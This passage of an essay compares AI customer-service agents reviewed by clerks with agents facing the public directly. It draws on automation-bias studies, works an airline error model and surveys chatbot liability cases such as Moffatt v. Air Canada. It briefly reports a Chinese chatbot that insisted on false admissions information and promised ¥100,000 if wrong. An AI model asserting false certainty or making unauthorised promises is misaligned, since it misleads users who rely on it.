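The groups performed similarly when the advice was correct, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. An organisation that replaces senior reviewers with junior ones may therefore see no change in its results until the agent makes a mistake. Even the experts in both studies got more than half of the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. They might do better in practice, since the mammogram study used simulated suggestions with far more errors than a hospital would tolerate.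 But they might also do worse, because people come to trust a system that is nearly always right and stop looking for its errors.

Experience also helps with some errors more than others. The less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept a suggestion that made an image look more serious than it was, but all three groups were about equally prone to errors of omission. Mosier's group even found that more experienced pilots were more likely to miss what the automation had failed to report. An expert reading a draft is well placed to spot a false sentence, but she has no such advantage in noticing an omission if nothing in the draft makes her think about the subject.

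Other studies mostly agree that expertise protects against automation bias. In a wound assessment experiment with 210 nurses and physicians, those with better diagnostic skills or specific training in wound care were less likely to accept false recommendations. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast cancer assessment with 20 radiology residents, reports an odds ratio of 0.09 for the higher level of training. That would mean the better-trained residents had less than a tenth of the odds of being misled, but an estimate this extreme from 20 people probably overstates the effect.

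Experts may express more scepticism about AI advice than they act on. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti also cover, Gaube and colleagues gave diagnostic advice to radiologists and to physicians with less expertise in reading images. The radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it supposedly came from an AI, but they still relied on it.

Experts can also trust automation too little. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that in about three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion, people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are. It also reported that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. The dermatologists rejected correct advice in more than a third of the cases where they had started out wrong. Employees are useful as checkers only if they can tell good output from bad. A clerk who deleted every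 draft would catch every invented answer, but the agent would then be useless to the airline.

### Laypeople beside experts

Even the least experienced radiologist knows far more than a patient, so comparisons among professionals can't show how a customer would behave. Few experiments compare professionals with laypeople directly. Romeo and Conti searched for research on professionals, and most of the comparisons they found were between more and less expert ones. The closest to a direct test in their review is a study by Nourani and colleagues, which compared people with and without knowledge of an AI system's subject. Novices showed more automation bias, while experts adjusted their trust as they saw more of the system's performance. Together with the small study in which laypeople rated all chatbots' medical answers favourably and physicians did not, this weakly supports the premise that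 employees resist automation bias better than the public does.

A less direct comparison comes from Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, who asked why some experiments find automation bias and others don't. They counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of those that found it had hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used participants with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unrelated to their work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three studies tested experts on tasks they really perform and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias had also given experts suitable tasks. (The three groups add up to ten studies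 rather than nine, so the counts are approximate.)

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias found in studies comes from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. Online workers, for example, earn more by finishing quickly. Expertise could also explain the pattern, since the participants who had a reason to care also knew the subject. Task difficulty could too, since many of the studies that found bias used harder tasks that involved predicting the future.

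If incentive is the main cause, the argument for treating the public differently is weaker in one respect. Like the online worker, the passenger who is about to cancel her ticket lacks expertise, but she has several hundred euros at stake and so has much more reason to get the answer right. The clerk has less reason to be careful than the passenger because the money isn't hers, and by the eightieth draft of the day she may be working much as an online worker does, quickly and for a fixed wage.

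Laypeople can also adjust their reliance when they see how often a system fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

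The participants did not trust the tool blindly. Under these rules, a tool that succeeds nine times out of ten is worth up to 45 cents to someone who expects to do as well with their own instructions, and the group that saw a single failure bid well below that. But participants adjusted only slightly to more failures. Five times as many reduced the average bid by less than a quarter. They had also just seen the results of ten attempts, whereas the passenger asks the airline's agent only once.

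Citations may reassure laypeople even more easily than they reassured the dermatologists. Chanda and colleagues point to an experiment in which citations increased non-experts' stated trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. That experiment measured stated trust, whereas the dermatology study measured what physicians did, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, the dermatologists almost always kept their answer when they thought the source did not fit, and readers who cannot tell whether a source fits lack that protection.

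### Time, and something to check against

Professionals usually work under time pressure, which could reduce their advantage. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts did this once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view, with a time limit for half of the images. In about 7% of cases, a wrong AI estimate replaced a correct human one, which is within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard and colleagues had found in other medical fields.

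Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but when they did occur, it left the experts' final estimates further from the truth. The experts also relied more on the AI in general when they were short of time. More experienced pathologists relied on it less.

Researchers measure this kind of leaning as the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves after seeing it:

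weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. This is sensible if the AI is as accurate as she is and its errors are independent of hers. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, according to the literature that Rosbach and colleagues review, but general practitioners moved 54% of the way towards an AI's assessment of cancer risk. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. Averaging is harmless when both estimates are roughly right, but a refund rule either exists or doesn't, so a clerk has to look it up.

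People check an automated system's output less when checking takes more effort. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that people are more likely to trust the output too much when verifying it is more complex. Kupfer and colleagues found that people verified less when dashboards condensed applicants' data into a few summary figures, although their decisions did not get worse.

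A check can fail even when the employee has formed her own view, because she may share the agent's mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of laypeople who use AI to diagnose themselves, draws on an experiment in which pathologists made a wrong estimate and then saw an AI recommendation that matched it, which reinforced their error. Time pressure weakened this effect. For the same reason, the agent's draft will convince a clerk who wrongly remembers that the airline used to accept doctors' notes, and an AI diagnosis of migraine will convince a patient who has already decided that her headache is one.

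An employee's own prejudices can also affect which advice she questions. In another experiment that Romeo and Conti review, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants an algorithm's scores for teachers and asked whether to renew the teachers' contracts. They found no general automation bias, but participants were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when the name was Dutch. An official who reviews an agent's recommendations in this way catches errors for some citizens but misses them for others.

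Outsiders can check an AI's output better when they have the relevant knowledge. When Dikmen and Burns gave non-experts some information about the field in which an AI was making predictions, the non-experts relied less on its incorrect predictions. This is more encouraging for the passenger than for a patient, who would have far more to learn.

Premise 2 therefore applies to employees as well as the public, and an airline cannot assume that its clerks will catch the agent's errors. Clerks have an advantage over passengers only if they know the subject, have time to check, have a reason to care and have a reliable source to check against. The clerk in the original example has all of these, while the passenger has only the reason to care and perhaps the time. But a new clerk with a queue of callers and no access to the fare rules may be no better than the passenger at catching the invented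 refund policy. Keeping such a clerk in the process adds very little protection, and less than the airline thinks.

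## One error rate in two deployments: a worked example

Premise 3 holds that the same errors do more harm when outsiders read them, and last longer before anyone corrects them. The size of both effects depends on how often readers catch errors and how often they report them. A calculation for the airline's agent needs four quantities:

- *n* is the number of answers the agent gives in a month.
- *e* is the error rate, the share of those answers that are wrong.
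- *d* is the catch rate, the share of wrong answers that the reader notices before acting on them.
- *q* is the chance that a reader who catches an error reports it to someone who can fix it.

The error rate is the same in both deployments, and only *d* and *q* change with the reader.

### Errors that get past the reader

uncaught errors = n × e × (1 − d)

Suppose the agent gives 100,000 answers a month and 2% of them, or 2,000, are wrong. If clerks read the answers first and catch 65% of the errors, 700 get through. If passengers read the answers directly and catch 10% of the errors, they act on the other 1,800, about 2.6 times as many.

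The 65% is loosely based on how often dermatologists kept their correct answer when an AI assistant offered a wrong one. The other inputs are assumptions, so the results illustrate how the quantities interact but are not a forecast for a real airline.

To let through only 700 errors a month, the public agent would need an error rate of 700 ÷ (100,000 × 0.9), or about 0.78%. The airline would have to eliminate about three-fifths of the agent's mistakes to make up for the missing clerks.

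### One wrong rule, repeated

Some errors happen once, while others recur whenever someone asks the same question. Suppose the agent gives the invented refund rule to everyone who asks about illness, and the airline corrects it as soon as one person reports it. Each reader either misses the error, with probability 1 − d, or catches and reports it, with probability d × q, or catches it and tells nobody. Readers who catch it and keep quiet are not misled, but they don't help the next person either. The average number of people misled before the first report is therefore the ratio of the first two probabilities:

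expected number misled = (1 − d) ÷ (d × q)

If clerks report half of the errors they catch, this gives 0.35 ÷ 0.325, or about one passenger who receives the wrong rule. If passengers report a tenth of the errors they catch, it gives 0.9 ÷ 0.01, or 90 passengers. The 90 is an average. Half the time, 62 or fewer passengers would be misled, but about one time in nine, 200 or more would be.

The ratio between the two deployments is now about 84, compared with 2.6 for uncaught errors, because three factors multiply. Passengers miss 2.6 times as many errors as clerks, while clerks catch 6.5 times as many as passengers and report five times the share of those they catch. If ten people a day ask about illness, a clerk will probably report the rule on the first day, while the first report from a passenger will take about ten days on average.

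If the month's 2,000 wrong answers are all unrelated, reporting one does nothing to prevent the others, so clerks still let through 700 and passengers still act on 1,800. If they instead come from 20 wrong rules, with 100 people asking about each, the clerks would let through only about 22 wrong answers before all 20 rules were corrected. The passengers would act on about 1,140, and about seven of the rules would still be in use at the end of the month. Clerks prevent most of the harm from repeated errors by getting the rules corrected, which also protects passengers whose own clerk would have missed the error.

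Improving the model does not close this gap. A lower error rate *e* means fewer wrong rules, but each wrong rule still misleads as many people, because *e* does not appear in the formula for that number.

A first report also doesn't guarantee a correction. The inspector general of the US health department checked whether hospitals had recorded known cases of patient harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that they had missed half, roughly parallel to the 50% assumed for clerks. According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, hospitals investigated few of the events they did record, and even fewer led to improvements. If the airline acts only on the third report, the expected numbers triple, to about three with clerks and 270 with passengers.

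On the other hand, misled passengers do eventually complain. The passenger in the original example learned the truth when the airline refused her claim three weeks later. At ten questions a day, about 190 people would have acted on the rule by then, so refusals put a rough limit on the damage if the airline's own monitoring doesn't find the error first. Refusals provide no such limit when the agent wrongly tells people they have no claim, because those people never apply.

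### Changing the assumptions

| Case | d | q | Uncaught errors a month | Misled by one repeated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks, original assumptions | 65% | 50% | 700 | 1 |
| Clerks who sometimes share the agent's mistake | 34% | 50% | 1,320 | 4 |
| Clerks who approve most drafts unread | 10% | 50% | 1,800 | 18 |
| Passengers, original assumptions | 10% | 10% | 1,800 | 90 |
| Passengers who report more often | 10% | 58.5% | 1,800 | 15 |
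| Passengers who see the policy text | 40% | 10% | 1,200 | 15 |
| Passengers who catch as much as clerks | 65% | 10% | 700 | 5 |

The 65% for clerks may be too high, because it covers only physicians who started with the right answer. The counts in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* imply another 44 decisions in which the physician's first answer and the assistant's answer were both wrong, and the physician never ended up right in any of them. With those included, the physicians reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the assistant was wrong, or 34%.

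If clerks approve most drafts without reading them and catch only 10% of errors, they let through as many errors as passengers do. The remaining difference in the table comes entirely from the assumption that clerks report half of the errors they catch. Clerks this inattentive would probably report less, and if they reported only 10%, they would be no better than passengers on either measure.

The assumption that passengers report only a tenth of the errors they catch may be too pessimistic. *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* (Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UK's competition authority, found that consumers took no action on 22% of the problems they had with purchases and contacted the seller or provider in 75% of the cases where they did act. These figures suggest a reporting rate of about 58.5%, which would reduce the number misled from 90 to about 15.

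But those consumers had already lost time or money, or suffered stress. A passenger who spots a wrong refund rule before cancelling has lost almost nothing and can ignore it. People in the survey who did nothing most often said the problem was not serious enough. Some people also don't know how to complain. New Zealand's financial regulator, the FMA (2025), found that only 29% of New Zealanders were confident they knew what steps to take if treated unfairly. The true rate for the airline probably lies somewhere between 10% and 58.5%.

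Passengers may also catch more than 10% of errors if checking is easy. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, with a chatbot's answer on screen and a web search one click away. The chatbot was wrong half the time. Of the participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did.

The study's statistical model implies that an otherwise average participant would have rejected a wrong answer about 65% of the time, but found the right one only about 15% of the time. The 65% figure better represents the catch rate if the passenger phones the airline when she doubts the refund rule, and the 15% figure is better if she has to work out the correct rule herself. The participants had advantages over the passenger, since they could find the answers on the open web and earned a small bonus for accuracy.

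The airline's choice of tone could lower the catch rate. Half the participants had a chatbot that used emojis and friendly phrases, and the same model implies that they would have rejected only about 47% of its wrong answers.

Showing passengers the relevant paragraph beside the answer should help them more than linking to it. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports similar behaviour among 900 American adults whose Google searches produced AI summaries. If showing the paragraph raised the passengers' catch rate to 40%, they would act on 1,200 errors a month instead of 1,800, and a repeated error about one rule would mislead 15 people instead of 90. The 40% is a guess, and would be too high for rules that are hard to apply.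 Even if passengers caught errors as often as clerks, a repeated error would mislead five times as many people, because fewer passengers would report it.

An average catch rate can also hide the worst errors. Suppose passengers catch half of the wrong rules 19% of the time and the other half only 1% of the time. The average is still 10%, but the expected number of passengers misled per wrong rule rises from 90 to about 516, because each rule in the 1% group misleads 990 people on average.

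### When some errors cost more than others

So far we have counted every error equally, but an overstated baggage fee costs the passenger much less than an invented refund rule. In the survey by Addario and colleagues, the median loss per incident was £32 and the mean was about £241 (£71.2 billion over 294.9 million incidents), so a minority of expensive problems accounts for much of the harm.

Suppose 1,800 of the agent's 2,000 monthly errors concern baggage fees and cost €15 each if uncaught, while 200 concern refunds and cost €300 each. The uncaught errors cost €30,450 a month if clerks catch 65% of each kind, and €78,300 if passengers catch 10%.

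Suppose the airline improves the public agent until only 700 errors get past passengers, the same number as get past clerks. All the eliminated errors are about baggage fees, which are easier to fix because the agent can copy the fees from a table. The uncaught errors still cost €61,800, about twice as much as with clerks. An airline that aimed only for an error rate of 0.78% would wrongly believe the two deployments were equally safe.

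Wrong refunds are a realistic concern. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on simulated airline customer service, where the agents could change bookings and issue refunds. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, although the newest models broke the rules much less often and severe violations were rare. The researchers calculate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They leave it out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

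### Why average accuracy misleads

A model's average accuracy does not show whether its errors are scattered or repeated. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 136 sets of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, they answered all four questions in a set correctly on all four tries for only 86% of the sets.

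The single-try figure matters to a passenger who asks once. The airline answers the same question thousands of times in many wordings, so it also needs to know how consistent the agent is.

The top models would have passed only about 60% of the sets if their errors had been spread at random. They did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. An airline's agent with this kind of fault would mislead everyone who worded the question that way, as with the repeated refund rule.

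Such faults are easy to miss in testing. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the sets with any failure had only one faulty question. A tester who tried one random question from such a set would miss the fault three times out of four. Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same question, so checking one model with another might not help much.

The human volunteers were no more accurate than the best models. Working without tools, they correctly answered the original question in 91% of the sets. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. A clerk can therefore usefully check an agent that makes fewer mistakes than she does, as long as she makes different ones.

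The airline can't take its error rate from these results, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had made at least one model fail, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and the models had no tools to look anything up. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tested agents on business tasks, is closer to the airline's situation. In that test, the model Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 17.60% of them every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for average accuracy and second for completing tasks every time, so an airline that chose by accuracy alone could pass over one of the most dependable models.

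## Who answers when a public-facing agent is wrong

A passenger who acts on a wrong answer bears the loss at first, and she gets her money back only if somebody has a legal duty to pay her. Premise 4 is that the deployer has that duty. Few courts have considered whether this is true when a customer-service chatbot is wrong. Jasper Wong, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, found only one decision directly on this question, from a Canadian small-claims tribunal. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, knew of no reported case in South Africa. Support for Premise 4 therefore comes largely from that one decision and from rulings about other kinds of AI output.

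### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced rate for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the chatbot telling customers who had already travelled to apply for the rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the website, which ruled out applications after travel.

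Moffatt also phoned the airline that day to ask how large the discount would be, and an employee quoted a fare of about $380 for each flight. The tribunal had no evidence of whether Moffatt and the employee discussed late applications. Moffatt then bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto at full price and applied for the discount on 17 November.

The airline refused. In February 2023, almost three months after the chatbot gave its answer, an employee responded to Moffatt's screenshot of it and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

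The tribunal treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, for which Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. Relying on it caused Moffatt a loss.

The airline owed its customer a duty of care because of their commercial relationship as service provider and consumer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He had little evidence about the chatbot because the airline did not tell him what kind of system it was.

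On reliance, Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the other page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know that only one part was accurate. The tribunal expected the airline to do the checking even though the correct rule was one click away, which is better access than many passengers would have.

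The case is famous for the idea that a chatbot is a "separate legal entity". The phrase is Rivers's, though *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) presents it as Air Canada's argument. The airline had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and Rivers wrote that this "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate entity. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons traces the airline's argument to vicarious liability, the rules on when an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs. Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

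He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02 in Canadian dollars. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $1,640.36, but the calculation of damages starts from $1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have received $10 too little.)

The decision does not bind other courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the document that contains its contract terms, but never filed the relevant part, so Rivers found that it had not proved a contractual defence. An airline may do better in a similar case if it files its terms or if the passenger has no screenshot.

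### Compensation for relying on a promise, or the promise itself

Damages for negligent misrepresentation cover what people lost by relying on a false statement, not what the statement promised. The difference hardly mattered to Moffatt, because the tribunal measured the loss against the bereavement fare and awarded roughly the discount the chatbot had described.

If the agent had told the passenger with the non-refundable ticket the truth, she would have changed her travel date, so her loss is the value of that change and the cost of the doctor's note. To get the refund, she would have to hold the airline to the agent's promise as though a clerk had made it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University law journal, suggests apparent authority as a basis for this. Under that doctrine, a company is bound when its own conduct leads a customer to reasonably believe that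 someone speaks for it. A chatbot with the company's branding and a customer-service role may create that belief.

A Chinese court, by contrast, did not hold a provider liable for its chatbot's promise. In June 2025 a user asked a language-model app about university admissions and received wrong information about a campus. The app insisted that it was right, promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and suggested that the user sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for ¥9,999, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the court dismissed the claim in January 2026 and that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

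The court reasoned that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot act as a company's agent or representative, so its promise does not express the company's intention. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the court classed the output as a service, not a product, so the user had to show fault and harm. The user had shown no real harm, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*, and the judges feared liability without fault would hold back innovation.

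The Hangzhou ruling conflicts with apparent authority, but a court could accept all of it and still find an airline negligent, as the Canadian tribunal did in Moffatt. That tribunal did not enforce a promise either. It found that the airline had carelessly described its own fares to a customer, who lost money as a result. The Chinese defendant, by contrast, had built and run a general-purpose app, and the university's campus was not part of its business.

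### Google's AI Overviews

Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop publishing false statements about a publishing house in these summaries (LG München I, 2026).

When anyone typed the publisher's name into Google's search box, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary for that search began with "yes". It accused the publisher of luring customers into subscriptions, connected it with unrelated companies and advised readers what to do about unjustified bills. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with those companies. One cited source was a law firm's warning that did not concern the publisher.

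The publisher complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that email address and referred the publisher to an online form. It asked for more information three weeks later. According to the publisher, a search on 10 February still produced similar text.

Google argued that readers could check the summary through its links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true but held that a speaker remains liable for a statement even if further research could disprove it. They compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, where readers may take in a self-contained claim without opening the paper. They also noted that the feature would lose much of its value if people had to check every link. The same could be said of an airline's agent, since a passenger who had to look up the fare rules after every answer would gain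 little by asking it.

The judgment is narrower than the headlines suggested. It is an interim injunction with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach and no damages. German law usually requires fault for compensation but not for such an injunction. The false statements were about the publisher itself, whereas Moffatt was a reader who relied on one. The judges did not decide whether a company must check such a summary only after a complaint, because this publisher had complained. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

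Four days later another German court ruled for Google. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) describes the case, in which a perfume maker objected to AI Overviews that named its brands and linked to sellers of cheaper imitations. The Regional Court Berlin II held that Google had not used the trademarks in its own commercial communication. It found that readers would recognise the text as a way of presenting search results, and that each statement matched a linked result.

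SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, regards the two rulings as compatible. The further a text goes beyond its sources, the more likely a court is to treat it as the provider's own statement. This distinction could protect a travel site that summarises many airlines' rules, but it would do little for an airline, because the fare rules are already its own words.

### How English law would treat the airline

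In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for AI harms in England and Wales. It does not bind any court, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it (*AI and liability*, 2026). No English court has yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement on a company's behalf, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026).

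The taskforce thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot on a business's website as speaking for the business, because the business implies that it has authorised what appears there. A person who merely passes on AI output, presented as such, without any knowledge or belief about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. The law firm Slaughter and May adds that a negligence claim should focus on careless choices in design, testing and deployment rather than on the wrong answer itself.

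The passenger could have serious difficulty proving that the airline was careless. A false refund rule is not enough proof, and the records that might provide it, such as test results and logs, belong to the airline. If the airline tested its agent thoroughly on refund questions and the agent still invented a rule, she might have to bear the loss. Rivers did not have to address this problem, because Air Canada offered no evidence that it had taken any care.

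Regulators can act without waiting for a passenger to sue. In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law. Under its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers. Few people would go to court over a €300 ticket, so the CMA's powers may matter more to an airline than private claims do.

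### What disclaimers can do

If an airline adds the line "AI can make mistakes. Please check our fare rules" under every answer, the warning can weaken a claim against the airline by making it less reasonable to rely on the answer. Liang reports that Chinese providers have so far defended themselves successfully when they could show both prominent, repeated warnings and technical safeguards, such as having the model look up documents before it answers.

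A warning can also reduce the compensation. Under English law, a court may cut an award if the injured person's own carelessness contributed to the harm. Mishcon de Reya gives the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it leads through serious, avoidable hazards. Unlike that driver, someone who has read only that AI can make mistakes does not know that a particular answer is wrong. Enyo Law notes that courts are also less likely to blame a private individual than a commercial user.

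The airline could go further and exclude liability in its terms of service, but two Singapore lawyers explain in the Business Times' *Chatbot glitches* (2025) why this may fail. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act lets a business exclude liability for financial harm caused by its negligence only if the exclusion is reasonable. The Act also limits how far a business can use small print to justify delivering something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected. The lawyers doubt that a company can present a chatbot as its customer service and then deny responsibility for what the chatbot tells people.

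The argument relies partly on a 2025 ruling in which Singapore's High Court penalised a lawyer for submitting citations that an AI tool had invented. The ruling is weaker support because a lawyer's duty to a court is stricter than a shop's duty to its customers.

Terms of service also bind only the people who accept them. The Munich publisher had not accepted any, so no terms could have removed its claim. The judges noted that the summary itself gave no sign that it might be unreliable, which suggests that a warning inside the answer would matter more than a general awareness that AI makes mistakes.

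A disclaimer that works in court may still not protect customers. In the flight simulations described earlier, students knew that their automated aid could be wrong and still followed most of its bad recommendations. If a warned passenger relies on the invented rule anyway, the disclaimer shifts the loss from the airline to her and gives the airline less reason to correct the rule.

The lawyers in the Business Times recommend that chatbots link directly to the relevant policy. Air Canada's chatbot did this, but Moffatt still relied on its answer and the airline was still held liable.

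### What product liability covers

A person injured by a defective product usually does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The EU's new product liability directive extends this principle to software. According to a European Parliament summary, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. DataGuidance explains that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, as does a company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on a product. An airline that sells or supplies an agent bought from another company under its own brand might therefore also count as a manufacturer.

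The directive would not help the passenger with the refund claim. It compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not for purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for businesses that sell agents, and notes that the American bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

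A patient might have a claim if a chatbot told her to lie down in a dark room when she had bleeding around the brain, although the directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, state that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar idea under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a severe skin reaction. The court ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

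A developer will probably compare its chatbot to that newspaper. The patient can answer that the fault lies in how the software works, because the chatbot processed her symptoms and produced advice for her alone, while the newspaper printed the same sentence for everyone. No court has decided this question under the new directive.

People with financial losses will still depend on national law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) preserves national claims based on contract or fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who supports new legislation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability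 rules* that lawmakers were still divided in October.

British law gives the patient less protection. Liability without fault generally applies only to AI inside a physical product, such as a household appliance, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing that limit.

### Citizens misled by a government agency

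Premise 4 is weakest in the United States when the government deploys the agent. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, asked Navy personnel staff how much he could earn from other work without losing it, and they gave him an outdated rule. He took on extra hours as a school bus driver, earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993.

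In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled that an official's mistake cannot oblige the government to make a payment that a statute forbids. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided by law. The court did not rule that officials' statements can never bind the government.

In an older case that differs even more from Moffatt, a local agent of the federal crop insurer told Idaho farmers that the insurer would cover their reseeded wheat, although its regulations excluded most of it. After a drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court held in 1947 that the regulations bound the farmers even if they didn't know about them, because the government had published them in the Federal Register. Air Canada lost in Moffatt after making a similar argument about a web page that its chatbot had linked to.

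The negligent misrepresentation claim that Moffatt won would fail against a federal agency. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims arising from misrepresentation.

The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky examined what this means for automated advice in *Automated Legal Guidance*, a 2020 Cornell Law Review article. One of their main examples is the Interactive Tax Assistant, an online tool from the IRS, the US tax authority. Taxpayers answer a series of questions, and the tool then states whether, for example, they can deduct an expense. Blank and Osofsky found that such tools often present complicated or disputed law as though it were simple, which they call "simplexity", and that some answers depart from the law.

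A taxpayer who follows a wrong answer from the IRS's assistant still owes the tax. She may also owe a penalty, because the IRS attaches a notice saying the assistant's answers are not the kind of written advice for which the law cancels penalties. People who can afford an accountant face less risk, since they can get advice about the law itself.

The tools in the 2020 article followed scripts that people had written, so their errors came from deliberate simplification. An agent built on a language model can also simplify the law, but it can invent a rule that no official approved as well. The citizen's legal position is the same in both cases.

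Blank and Osofsky also prepared a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. In 2022 the Conference recommended that agencies consider accepting good-faith reliance on an automated tool as a defence against penalties. Such a defence would spare a taxpayer the penalty but would not give Richmond his pension. A correct answer is the only real protection for someone in his position, so an agency has more reason than an airline to prevent errors before they reach the public, even though it has less to fear from a lawsuit.

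### Errors that stay inside the organisation

When the clerk deletes the invented refund rule from a draft, the airline loses a few seconds of her time and nobody outside the company has a claim. If an internal agent gives the airline a bad fuel forecast, the airline pays for the extra fuel. It can try to recover the money from the agent's supplier, but the National Law Review reports that suppliers' contracts increasingly shift liability to the buyer.

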